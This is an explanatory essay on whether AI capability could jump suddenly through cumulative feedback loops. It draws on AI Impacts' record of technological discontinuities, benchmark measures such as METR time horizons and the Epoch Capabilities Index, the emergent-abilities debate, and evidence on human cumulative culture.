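# Whether AI progress could arrive in sudden jumps through cumulative learning feedback loops

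## What a sudden jump is, and what accumulation has to do with it

Researchers disagree about whether AI will keep improving gradually. Some expect a sudden jump, in which AI systems would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months or even weeks. The better-known explanation for how this could happen is that a single system becomes far cleverer than any before it. Another explanation is accumulation, in which AI systems gather data, experience, tools and research results, and each round of work builds on the last.

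Suppose that in March a company's AI can do a day of a programmer's work, and by June it can run a research laboratory. The June system may simply be smarter, with a new design that lets it solve on the first try problems that the March system couldn't. Or the March system may have begun to build on its own results by writing better training software, keeping notes on what worked, and helping to make a successor that did the same a little faster. The two cases could look alike from outside, but they call for different precautions, because a new design can arrive without warning, while a process that builds on its own results has to go through several rounds before it gets far.

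### Raw capability and accumulation

Raw capability is what one fixed AI system can do the first time it tries a task, without stored experience, outside tools or a successor it helped to build. A person shows something close to it when working alone, without even a pencil, on a kind of puzzle they have never seen. So does a language model (a program trained to predict text, like those behind ChatGPT) when it answers an unfamiliar mathematics problem in one go.

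In a cumulative process, the results of each round are kept and used in the next. For example, the cooks in a restaurant may write down every dish that worked and plan the next menu from their notes. Similarly, an AI model that writes programs may save each working script to a shared library, so that later copies of the model start with those scripts instead of from nothing.

In a feedback loop, an improvement in a system leads to further improvement of the same system. A shop that earns more can stock more, which draws more customers, who bring in more money. AI research has the same form once AI does part of it, since a better model can write better training code, which yields a better model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempts to measure that loop inside one company. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic,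 the developer of the Claude models, gave METR access to internal evidence and then redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

Work can accumulate without feedback. A bricklayer lays each row of bricks on the one below, so the work is cumulative, but the finished rows don't make the next one faster to lay. The argument that accumulation could cause a sudden jump in AI progress holds only if stored results speed up the next round enough to produce one.

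Raw capability is also hard to separate from accumulation, because training is itself accumulation. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes modern AI methods as mostly ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from the simple process of training a predictor on a very large body of data. People wrote much of the text in that data over centuries. After training, what the model has learned from that text is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and counts as raw capability.

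Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, suggests that, roughly, the first stage of training gives a model knowledge, later training gives it access to that knowledge, and the harness (the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and instructions) lets it apply the knowledge. By the definition above, both kinds of training count as part of raw capability, but the harness does not. However, if a company records what its model does at work and trains the next model on the records, the new model absorbs experience that was outside the old one. The new model may then do better even without tools or notes, and one cannot tell whether a cleverer design or a larger store of experience made the difference by testing the model, only by knowing how the gain came about.

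### A step, a change of rate, and growth that is fast but smooth

The word "jump" can describe several different shapes on a chart. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, gives a strict definition. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that matches people in all areas. A discontinuity occurs when a particular advance pushes some measure of progress well above the level expected from past progress. Its size is the number of years that progress at the old rate would have taken to produce the same gain. AI Impacts finds a discontinuity of a bit over five years in the ratings of chess programs in 2007. It sets aside measures that start from zero, since the first scooter of a new brand would otherwise count as an infinitely large jump in the number of such scooters.

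To distinguish the shapes that progress can take, suppose an index of AI ability stands at 100 and would normally rise by 10 points a year.

| End of year | Old trend | Step in the level | Change of rate | Fast but smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 130 |
| 3 | 130 | 180 | 150 | 170 |
| 4 | 140 | 190 | 180 | 250 |
| 5 | 150 | 200 | 210 | 410 |
| 6 | 160 | 210 | 240 | 730 |

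In the column for a step, a new system adds 50 points in a single day of year 3, on top of that year's usual 10. At the usual pace, 50 points would take five years, so this is a five-year discontinuity, about the size of the one in chess. Afterwards the index grows at its old pace but stays 50 points above its former path.

When the rate changes, no single day stands out. From the start of year 3, the index climbs by 30 points a year instead of 10, and halfway through year 5 it passes the index that had the step. A lasting change of rate therefore matters more in the long run than a single step of moderate size.

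In the last column the yearly gain doubles every year, from 10 points in year 1 to 320 in year 6. The gain in year 6 alone equals 32 years of progress at the pace of year 1, and a chart of the whole period looks like a cliff. But the trend never changed, so anyone who had noticed the doubling by year 3 could have predicted the figure for year 6. Someone who extended the early gains in a straight line would have called it an enormous jump. AI Impacts acknowledges that choosing how to extrapolate takes judgement, and in this case the choice determines whether year 6 counts as a jump.

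A feedback loop on its own tends towards this last shape. AI Impacts says that a loop in which AI improves AI "would not strictly be a discontinuity", because each step would be only a little faster than the one before. It adds that growth could become so fast, so soon, that people living through it would hardly be able to tell it from a discontinuity.

Accumulation can produce the other shapes too, so the shape of a curve does not by itself identify the cause. A feedback loop that lacks one part, such as a model good enough to run experiments unsupervised, may start running when that part arrives, and the rate of progress changes from then on. A true step can come from an overhang, which is a stock of data, computing power or knowledge that lies unused until a missing piece makes it useful all at once. For example, a hospital might hold twenty years of scans that no program can interpret,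 and the first program able to interpret them would put them all to use within a week.

Infrequent measurement makes it even harder to tell a step from a change of rate. Someone who read the invented index only at the end of years 2 and 4 would see it rise from 120 to 190 after a step, and from 120 to 180 after a change of rate.

### What the common measures measure

Real AI progress has no single agreed index. Three measures come up again and again in the evidence, and each captures something different.

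The time horizon expresses difficulty in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, timed on human experts, that an AI completes with a stated reliability, usually 50 per cent. METR hires professionals to do software tasks against the clock, runs the AI on each task six times, and fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In the simplest version, if *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, the curve is

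log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*,

where α reflects the AI's ability and β how quickly longer tasks defeat it. At *p* = 50 per cent the left side is zero, so the time horizon is *t* = 2^(α/β). GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, comes out at about 4 minutes; GPT-5, from 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. These figures do not tell how long the AI can work unattended, and AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people. The human yardstick is also someone new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day.

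Equal multiples on this scale are not equal gains. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 METR tasks and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. A rise from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. METR also ran short of long tasks, and in May 2026 it warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added far longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remained weaker where the work called for judgement. When asked to design new tests for AI, they produced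 none that METR's staff considered useful.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, puts many tests on one scale. AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, stop distinguishing well between models as scores approach full marks, so no single benchmark covers a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined them by assuming that a model of capability *C* scores σ(α(*C* − *D*)) on a benchmark of difficulty *D*. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 per cent, and α, a different quantity from the one above, sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Because many models share some benchmarks, the method can rank models that never took the same test. The research institute Epoch AI runs the index and compares it to an IQ test. It fixes the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude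 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Ho and colleagues concede that ability is not really one number, and a developer that tunes its model to popular benchmarks can inflate the score.

ECI scores rise roughly in line with the logarithm of the time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. The same progress can therefore look like a straight line on an ECI chart and an exponential curve on a time horizon chart. A step or a sharp change of rate shows up on both charts, so either is better evidence than an upward bend in one of them. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a change of rate in April 2024, when the best ECI score began to rise almost twice as fast.

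Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Later stages turn it into a usable assistant. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the model's average error after the first stage on text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. Raschka uses the example sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model is given the first three words and assigns "chocolate" a probability of one in four, the loss on that word is −ln(0.25), or about 1.39. If the probability is one in two, the loss is about 0.69. The pretraining loss is the average of these losses over a long text.

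Of the three measures, pretraining loss comes closest to raw capability, since tools and memory don't affect it, but it leaves a lot out. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which training rewards a model for good answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Comparisons between companies are also shaky because companies split text into units differently and train on different data, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out.

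Figures from within one company are more useful. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to them. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At the new pace, six months bring as much improvement as three and a half years did before, so a change of rate can add up to the equivalent of a sizeable step in the time between two model releases.

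All three measures miss gains from accumulation because they test models as their makers left them. METR gives the AI tools, but nothing the AI works out in one of its six runs per task carries over to the next. A system that became much better by keeping its own notes for a year could look unchanged on all three.

### Four loops and the question of warning

Two more terms recur in the debate. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. A takeoff can be fast without containing any discontinuity, a point that comes up repeatedly in the long dispute between the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the work that produces better AI, which then does that work better.

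Accumulation could feed back into AI progress along four routes:

- **Data:** people use a system, and the records of that use help to train the next one.
- **Tools:** AI systems write software that makes AI systems more capable.
- **Learning in use:** a system keeps what it learns on the job, and its many copies share it.
- **AI research:** AI designs, tests and trains its own successors.

The loops run at different speeds. A saved tool can help with the next task minutes later, but a new model takes far longer. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. A loop's generation time, which is how long one cycle takes, affects how sudden any acceleration would feel.

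The shape of progress also affects how much warning people get. According to AI Impacts, a large discontinuity would make it more likely that one party gains a decisive advantage over all others, that a great deal depends on a single moment of deployment, and that very sudden surprises occur in general. People can't see a step coming by watching the measure. They can see a change of rate only after it has happened, and only if they measure often. Smooth acceleration gives the most warning in principle, provided that people extrapolate the right curve and the acceleration lasts long enough for them to act.

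Even specialists with good data find the first of those conditions hard to meet. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra raised the forecast in case the recent pace was faster. Within weeks METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, though with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66, and by early March Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considered the forecast much too conservative. That surprise did not require a discontinuity.

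When a feedback loop causes the jump, observers can at least track something besides test scores. Lorica names the share of model development done by AI as a quantity to watch in 2027. The other loops have similar measures, such as how much of a model's training data comes from earlier models' work, or how much better a system performs after a month in a job than on its first day.

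## How often technologies jump, and when a jump is only in the measurement

The history of other technologies gives a first idea of how likely a jump in AI is. If engineers had often made a century's progress in one step, a similar jump in AI would need no special explanation. AI Impacts tried to count such jumps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it kept expanding until 2020.

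### Jumps in the historical record

AI Impacts wanted to know how easy it is to find large jumps, so it looked where it expected them. It gathered about ninety suggestions from Facebook, Quora, people answering a bounty, and web searches for abrupt-looking graphs (AI Impacts, 2019). It chose among them without a formal procedure and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, including building heights, book prices and the speed of transatlantic messages.

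AI Impacts measured each jump as the years of progress it represented at the earlier rate, minus the years that had passed. If a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, a new machine that takes it to 800 brings 100 years of progress, so the jump counts as 95 years. A researcher then judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside any plausible continuation of it.

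Of the 38 trends, 20 contained a jump of at least ten years of progress, and 15 contained one of at least a hundred years. Twelve trends contained a robust jump of at least a hundred years, and ten events caused all of these robust jumps.

Nuclear weapons are one of the ten. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from about half the power of TNT per unit of weight to about twice. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, had about 4,500 times the power of TNT, according to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), which is about 7,000 years of progress at the old rate. But AI Impacts found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar, so whether there was a jump depends on the measure.

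The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how smooth progress can produce a jump. Ships had always held the speed record for the crossing. Aeroplanes had been improving since 1903, but they couldn't affect that record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first to do so, a modified bomber, averaged around four times the speed of the fastest liner. In the speed of carrying a military load across the ocean, that was a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate. Grace points out that someone comparing the trends for rockets and planes could have predicted a similar jump in 1957, when the first intercontinental missile flew.

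The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Lacking a full record of the largest ships, the researchers compared it with Royal Navy warships. If warship size had grown exponentially, the *Great Eastern* would have come about 400 years early. But warship size followed something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises toward infinity at a fixed date, and against that curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. These estimates use the same ship size and differ only because of the choice of curve.

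In the trends AI Impacts studied, the average chance of a large, robust jump was about 0.1 per cent in any one year, or roughly 1 per cent in a decade. These jumps still accounted for about 14 per cent of all progress because each was so large. AI Impacts offers its figures only as a loose upper bound, since it picked trends it expected to jump.

The figures also apply imperfectly to AI. Sixteen of the trends tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and these averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the rest. A score on one AI test is more like a feature than like the overall usefulness of AI, so jumps on single tests should be more common than jumps in what AI is worth. The investigation did not count jumps of less than ten years, so there is no base rate for jumps of two or three years, which could matter a great deal in a field as fast as AI.

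Jumps also tend to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends changed pace sharply, and in 14 of them a change of pace coincided with a jump. In 1987, for example, a new ceramic raised the highest temperature at which any known material conducts electricity without resistance by as much as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. Afterwards the record climbed by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace calls the link a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

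### Reasons to expect a jump near human-level AI

AI could be an exception to the base rate. AI Impacts collected eleven arguments that it is, and answered each. Six of them concern raw capability. One is that intelligence may depend on a single simple insight, so whoever finds it will leap ahead. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet jumps are rare. Another is that more hardware may bring disproportionate gains, as a somewhat larger brain seems to have done for humans. AI Impacts replies that if hardware helped that much, developers would already have bought a lot of it. It gives a similar answer to a related argument from the speed of human evolution, which is that evolution was not selecting for the things humans excel at.

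Human-level AI might also have a new trait that starts at a high level, just as aeroplanes started out 40 feet wide without passing through smaller sizes. AI Impacts answers that if the new trait mattered, some older and broader measure would jump too, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. Another argument is that the first machine to match people on every skill a job requires might far exceed them on most of those skills. But this should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another, and people can often use the machine's better skills earlier, as drivers use computers to navigate. The sixth argument is that AlphaZero, a program that mastered several board games, was itself a jump, but AI Impacts had not investigated this claim.

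Three arguments for a sudden jump in AI progress rest on accumulation. One is the intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement. The other two concern accumulated computing power. The first of these is that a human-level system would be cheap to copy, so a huge number could soon exist. The second is that if finding the right design takes far more computing power than running it, whoever finds it will already own enough hardware to run a great many copies. AI Impacts replies that the copies would only replace slightly worse software, as a new audio player replaces an old one on millions of computers. It concedes that copying could amplify a jump that had some other cause.

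The last two arguments are that a small improvement can make a technology much more useful. In the first, a slightly better boat may be the first to reach the next island. AI Impacts answers by imagining guns that become a hundred times more useful once bullets pass 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so bullet speed might jump without a jump in value for money. In the second, a system slightly better than people may suddenly win work that people used to do. AI Impacts answers that people differ in skill and tasks differ too, so machines overtake people bit by bit.

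None of the eleven arguments convinced AI Impacts that AI is more likely to jump than other technologies, whose base rate of jumps it called "extremely low", though it considers the question open. It reached that view by March 2018. By 2020, Grace had concluded that large jumps were more common than expected, though still not very common. Unlike its other answers, AI Impacts' answer to the intelligence explosion argument relies on the fact that feedback loops are everywhere and very rarely come to dominate. AI Impacts says quantitative models of the particular loop in AI could overturn that answer.

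### How a scale makes or hides a jump

Aeroplanes did not affect the Atlantic record until they passed a threshold, and many AI tests work the same way. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If an AI gets each step right with probability *p*, regardless of the others, it completes the task with probability *p*⁵⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Average mistakes in 50 steps | Success on the whole task |
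|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.0 | 0.5% |
| 93% | 3.5 | 2.7% |
| 96% | 2.0 | 13% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |

Accuracy rises by three points from each row to the next, but success on the whole task stays close to zero and then jumps. A small test makes the jump look even more sudden. At 90 per cent accuracy the AI succeeds about once in 194 attempts, so a tester who sets it 100 such tasks has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no successes.

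The leap is real for anyone who needs the whole task done. A laboratory that wants AI to run experiments unattended gains a great deal from the last improvement in the table but almost nothing from the first. Still, nothing in the model changed abruptly, and anyone who tracked its mistakes could have predicted the final row. A feedback loop that depends on long, unattended tasks might therefore start within a few model versions, even if the models improve steadily.

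The same arithmetic can hide a jump. If accuracy per step rose from 90 to 95 per cent overnight, a tester who used only 500-step tasks would miss it, because success would stay at practically zero. Averages can hide jumps too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how small language models learn to continue a repeated sequence by looking back at its first occurrence. The models learn this abruptly, within a narrow window early in training, but their average error over all text shows only a small bump.

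### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether real language models jump or only seem to. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, but a version trained with about 2 × 10²² operations did much better. Wei and colleagues knew that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual gains, but they considered this an incomplete explanation because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests.

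Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring created the apparent jumps. Their formula is the one behind the table above, with the length of the answer in place of the number of steps. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic answers by how far each was from the correct string of digits, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance under the old scoring. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a point only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability.

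They also made jumps on multiple-choice tests disappear by using the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that this score can improve even when a model has learned nothing about the task. On questions with four options, each correct equally often, a model that always gives the first option 100 per cent averages 1.5. One that always gives each option 25 per cent averages a much better 0.75, though neither can tell which answer is right. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes the 2024 paper's conclusion that abilities appear when pretraining loss reaches a tipping point, and that continuous scoring does not remove this tipping point.

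In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add long numbers hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting state and the order of its data. They then tested the models on sums longer than any in training. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, one that had learned a general method and one that had not, and the clusters remained when the team used a continuous measure of error. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped. Someone who trains one model at each size may therefore see a jump, at a size that depends partly on chance.

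No model below a certain size ever learned the method, so there was also a true threshold, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Zhao and colleagues saw the same split when they partly reset and retrained a 500-million-parameter language model 80 times. Developers can't afford to train their largest models repeatedly, so a single skill could surprise them even while the odds of learning it change smoothly.

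By November 2026, Barez and colleagues had concluded that the way models are scored explains only some of the reported jumps, because researchers also see sharp transitions in continuous measures and inside the models. Even a real jump can build up gradually. In grokking, for example, a model memorises its training examples and much later suddenly begins to solve new ones. Researchers who looked inside such models found that the general method for solving them had been developing steadily in between. That growth could in principle serve as a warning, but so far researchers have nearly always identified such signs afterwards, by going back through saved copies of a model they had already studied.

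All of this concerns single skills. Models learn different skills at different times, so overall progress can be smooth even when many skills improve in small jumps. General ability would jump only if models learned many skills at about the same time.

### Whether capability has a vertical axis at all

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the more basic objection that AI capability has no scale on which one unit always means the same amount, as a degree does for temperature. Without such a scale, we can't tell how big a leap was. Someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but it would be absurd to call them 50 per cent better.

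The time horizon shows the problem most clearly. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If minutes measured capability evenly, that update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis suspects that the exponential growth in time horizons reflects people more than AI, because the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the distance between two models depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumes, and a version with straight lines fits the data about as well. Pretraining loss is like human reaction time, which is somewhat related to intelligence, but reacting twice as fast doesn't make a person twice as intelligent.

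This rules out many statements about how large a jump was, but some claims about jumps survive it. A rise that happens in a day still happens in a day, however one stretches the axis. A sudden change of rate survives as well. Let *x*(*t*) be the score at time *t*, and let *f* be any smooth rescaling that keeps the order of scores. The rate of progress on the new scale is then

*f*′(*x*) · *x*′(*t*).

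The score *x* is the same just before and just after a break, so the factor *f*′(*x*) is also the same, and a rate that doubles on one scale doubles on the other. Comparing rates in 2020 and 2026 is less safe, because the scores are far apart and the scale may be stretched differently at each.

The argument fails if the scale itself has a kink where the break appears, and Lewis suspects that such a kink explains the apparent acceleration of 2024. METR's suite combined very short tasks with longer ones, and a small gain in ability probably moves the score more on the longer ones. The trend bends at about the point where models move from the short tasks to the longer ones. In Epoch AI's index, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. The two measures might therefore share a distortion, in which case their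 agreement would prove little. Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive, but it is a good reason to compare two periods on one uniform set of tasks. The objection applies less to the sevenfold change of rate in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which doesn't combine several tests, but that change doesn't show how much more capable the models became.

Lewis also accepts that people can rank models and can roughly rank the gaps between them, much as they can see that the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is. Ranking models is enough for one useful test of a jump, which is to count the months until rivals match a new model.

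Lewis considers economic effects the least bad summary of progress, because they measure something people care about directly. What customers will pay for an upgrade shows what it is worth to them, and a doubling of unemployment would need no interpretation. For a narrower question, such as whether AI threatens computer security, one can look at break-ins and insurance premiums. Economic figures follow capability only loosely, however. In 2025 and 2026 the time horizon rose from about one hour to about five, while METR's estimate of AI's effect on programmers' speed went from a loss of about 20 per cent to a tentative gain of the same size. A jump in economic figures could therefore come from a change in how people use AI, with no jump in the models. Lewis acknowledges that these figures are also of little use as an early warning, because they change only after a system is in use.

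## The human case: better brains or accumulated culture

No earlier machine became generally intelligent, so people who argue about sudden jumps in AI also look at human evolution, the one known case in which general intelligence appeared.

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived several million years ago. Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same layout. Yet chimpanzees still fish for termites with twigs, while humans have built cities and space stations. This happened fast by evolutionary standards. Our ancestors made stone tools about 2.5 million years ago, *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, farming began about 12,000 years ago and writing about 6,000 years ago. Some argue that if a fairly small change to an ape's brain had such large effects, a fairly small change to an AI system might too.

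The argument depends on what changed in humans. Individuals may have become much better at reasoning, a gain in raw capability that would let a person alone on an island work out far more than a chimpanzee would. Or humans may have begun to keep what earlier generations had learned and add to it, a form of accumulation that anthropologists call cumulative culture.

### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

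The most direct comparison is in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007), which tested 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans on 16 tasks. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or using a stick to reach food. The other six were social, such as copying a solution or working out what someone was trying to do. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have done better than the apes on both kinds.

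In tests by Herrmann and colleagues, children outscored both chimpanzees and orangutans only on the social tasks, where the children got about 74 per cent right and the apes between 33 and 36 per cent. On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees each got about 68 per cent right, and orangutans about 59 per cent. Chimpanzees beat the children at adding up quantities and using a tool. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have special skills for learning from others, which develop early and let a child absorb everything else its group knows.

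The result is consistent with a large difference in individual reasoning between humans and chimpanzees. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children's brains had years of growth ahead. The children had also been using language for about a year, and a human ran every test, which may have helped them on the social tasks. The children did better than the apes on three tasks that required them to judge cause and effect before acting. Separating the effects of brain growth from those of culture would require raising children without any culture, which would be unethical.

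### How a people can lose skills

If a group's technology depends mostly on accumulated culture, it should be able to rise or fall while its members' brains stay the same. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that such a fall happened in Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians' toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and sewn canoes.

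The Tasmanians' ancestors had made some of the missing things. Archaeologists have found bone tools on the island dating back at least 18,000 years. At one site, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 by 4,000 years ago, and bone tools vanished altogether about 3,500 years ago. Meanwhile, the stone tools became somewhat finer.

Henrich's explanation is that difficult skills need a large pool of people to learn from. Learners try to copy the most skilled person they know. Most do worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. The more learners there are, the better the best one is likely to be. Let *N* be the number of people who learn from one another, α the amount by which a typical copy falls short of the original, and β how much the copies vary. Average skill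 then changes in each generation by

Δ*z* = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

With the invented values α = 8 and β = 1, average skill in a difficult craft rises by about 0.87 per generation when there are 4,000 learners but falls by about 0.52 when there are 1,000. For an easier craft with α = 5, the same drop in learners only slows the improvement, from 3.87 to 2.48 per generation. The difficult craft needs about 1,670 learners to avoid decline, and Henrich estimates that Tasmania had roughly 800. The model can therefore explain why stone tools improved while bone tools disappeared, without any change in intelligence.

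Others have argued that Tasmanians gave up these tools because they weren't worth making in that climate. Henrich answers that people in Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived in similar cold and also hunted seals, but used bows, barbed spears, nets and sewn canoes. One island is still weak evidence for a general law, and archaeologists dispute parts of the record, including whether Tasmanians ever fished.

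The model has some support from laboratory experiments in which volunteers pass a design, such as one for a paper aeroplane or a basket, along a chain and each tries to improve it. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, a 2024 review, reports that designs are more likely to improve when volunteers can teach or talk, and when groups are larger or only partly connected. The volunteers don't need to understand why a better design works.

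The same is true of some traditional knowledge. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and long soaking and toasting make it edible. A clever cook who shortened the recipe would notice nothing wrong, because amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still do serious harm over the years. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, use this case to show that a tradition can contain more knowledge than any one person could work out.

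Richerson and Boyd also give individual intelligence a role. Across species, larger brains go with more individual learning as well as more social learning. The two also work together, because an idea that hardly anyone has yet can't spread much by copying, so individuals have to discover it for themselves. They call cumulative culture "a major part of the answer" to why humans have such large brains, which leaves room for other causes.

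The timing also points towards culture. People had brains about as large as ours for well over 200,000 years before anyone farmed. If raw intelligence were enough for civilisation, we would expect farming to have started sooner, though changes in climate and in the brain's finer structure could explain part of the delay.

### What animals pass on

Two experiments published in 2024 suggest that some other animals can learn from each other what they could not discover alone. Many researchers used to think that only humans could do this. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024), researchers gave 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a machine that dispensed food. To work it, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. None succeeded in three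 months. The researchers then trained one female in each of the two groups, and 14 others learned by watching. The skill was still hard to learn, and one chimpanzee saw it done 289 times without learning it.

Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, found much the same in an insect. Colonies without a trained bee failed to open a two-step puzzle box in up to 24 days, but 5 of 15 bees that watched a trained one learned how. In both experiments, humans supplied the invention and the animals only passed it on, so neither shows animals improving a skill round after round. Homing pigeons come closer, because pairs find shorter routes home when experimenters keep replacing one bird with a newcomer. But *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* (2024) reproduced this with very simple simulated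 agents, so the improvement may require little intelligence.

In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) conclude from evidence of this kind that human culture is special because it is open-ended, meaning that it can keep producing new kinds of things. They do not consider accumulation or faithful copying special to humans. Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, similarly distinguishes refining the use of a known effect, as when people make a better sail, from finding a new effect to use, as they did with electricity. Derex argues that only new effects keep culture accumulating without limit.

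Some researchers doubt that animals accumulate much culture. *The transition from animal to human culture* describes animal traditions as spreading and persisting but generally not improving. Both sides agree that only human culture is open-ended, which weakens the claim that storing results is enough for open-ended progress. An AI system that saves every script it writes could become very efficient at one kind of work and then stop improving. If finding new kinds of work takes better reasoning, better brains are part of the explanation for human progress.

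### A ratchet in numbers

A ratchet is a wheel that turns forward but cannot slip back, and anthropologists use the word for culture that keeps its gains. A small model shows how much depends on keeping them. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose each generation keeps a share *s* of what the last one knew and adds a fixed amount *i*. If *K* is the stock of knowledge, the next generation has

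*K*′ = *sK* + *i*.

Knowledge stops growing when the amount lost, (1 − *s*)*K*, equals the amount added, *i*, which happens at *K* = *i*/(1 − *s*). With *i* = 10, a society that keeps 90 per cent of its knowledge settles at 100, and one that keeps 99 per cent settles at 1,000, ten times as much, even though its people are no more inventive.

However, a society that keeps 99 per cent takes about ten times as many generations to approach its ceiling. It needs about 69 generations to close half the distance, while one that keeps 90 per cent needs about 7. If a society that had settled at 100 suddenly began to keep 99 per cent, it would reach 109 after one generation, 186 after ten and 671 after a hundred. On a chart, growth would start at once and then gradually slow, with no sudden jump in level.

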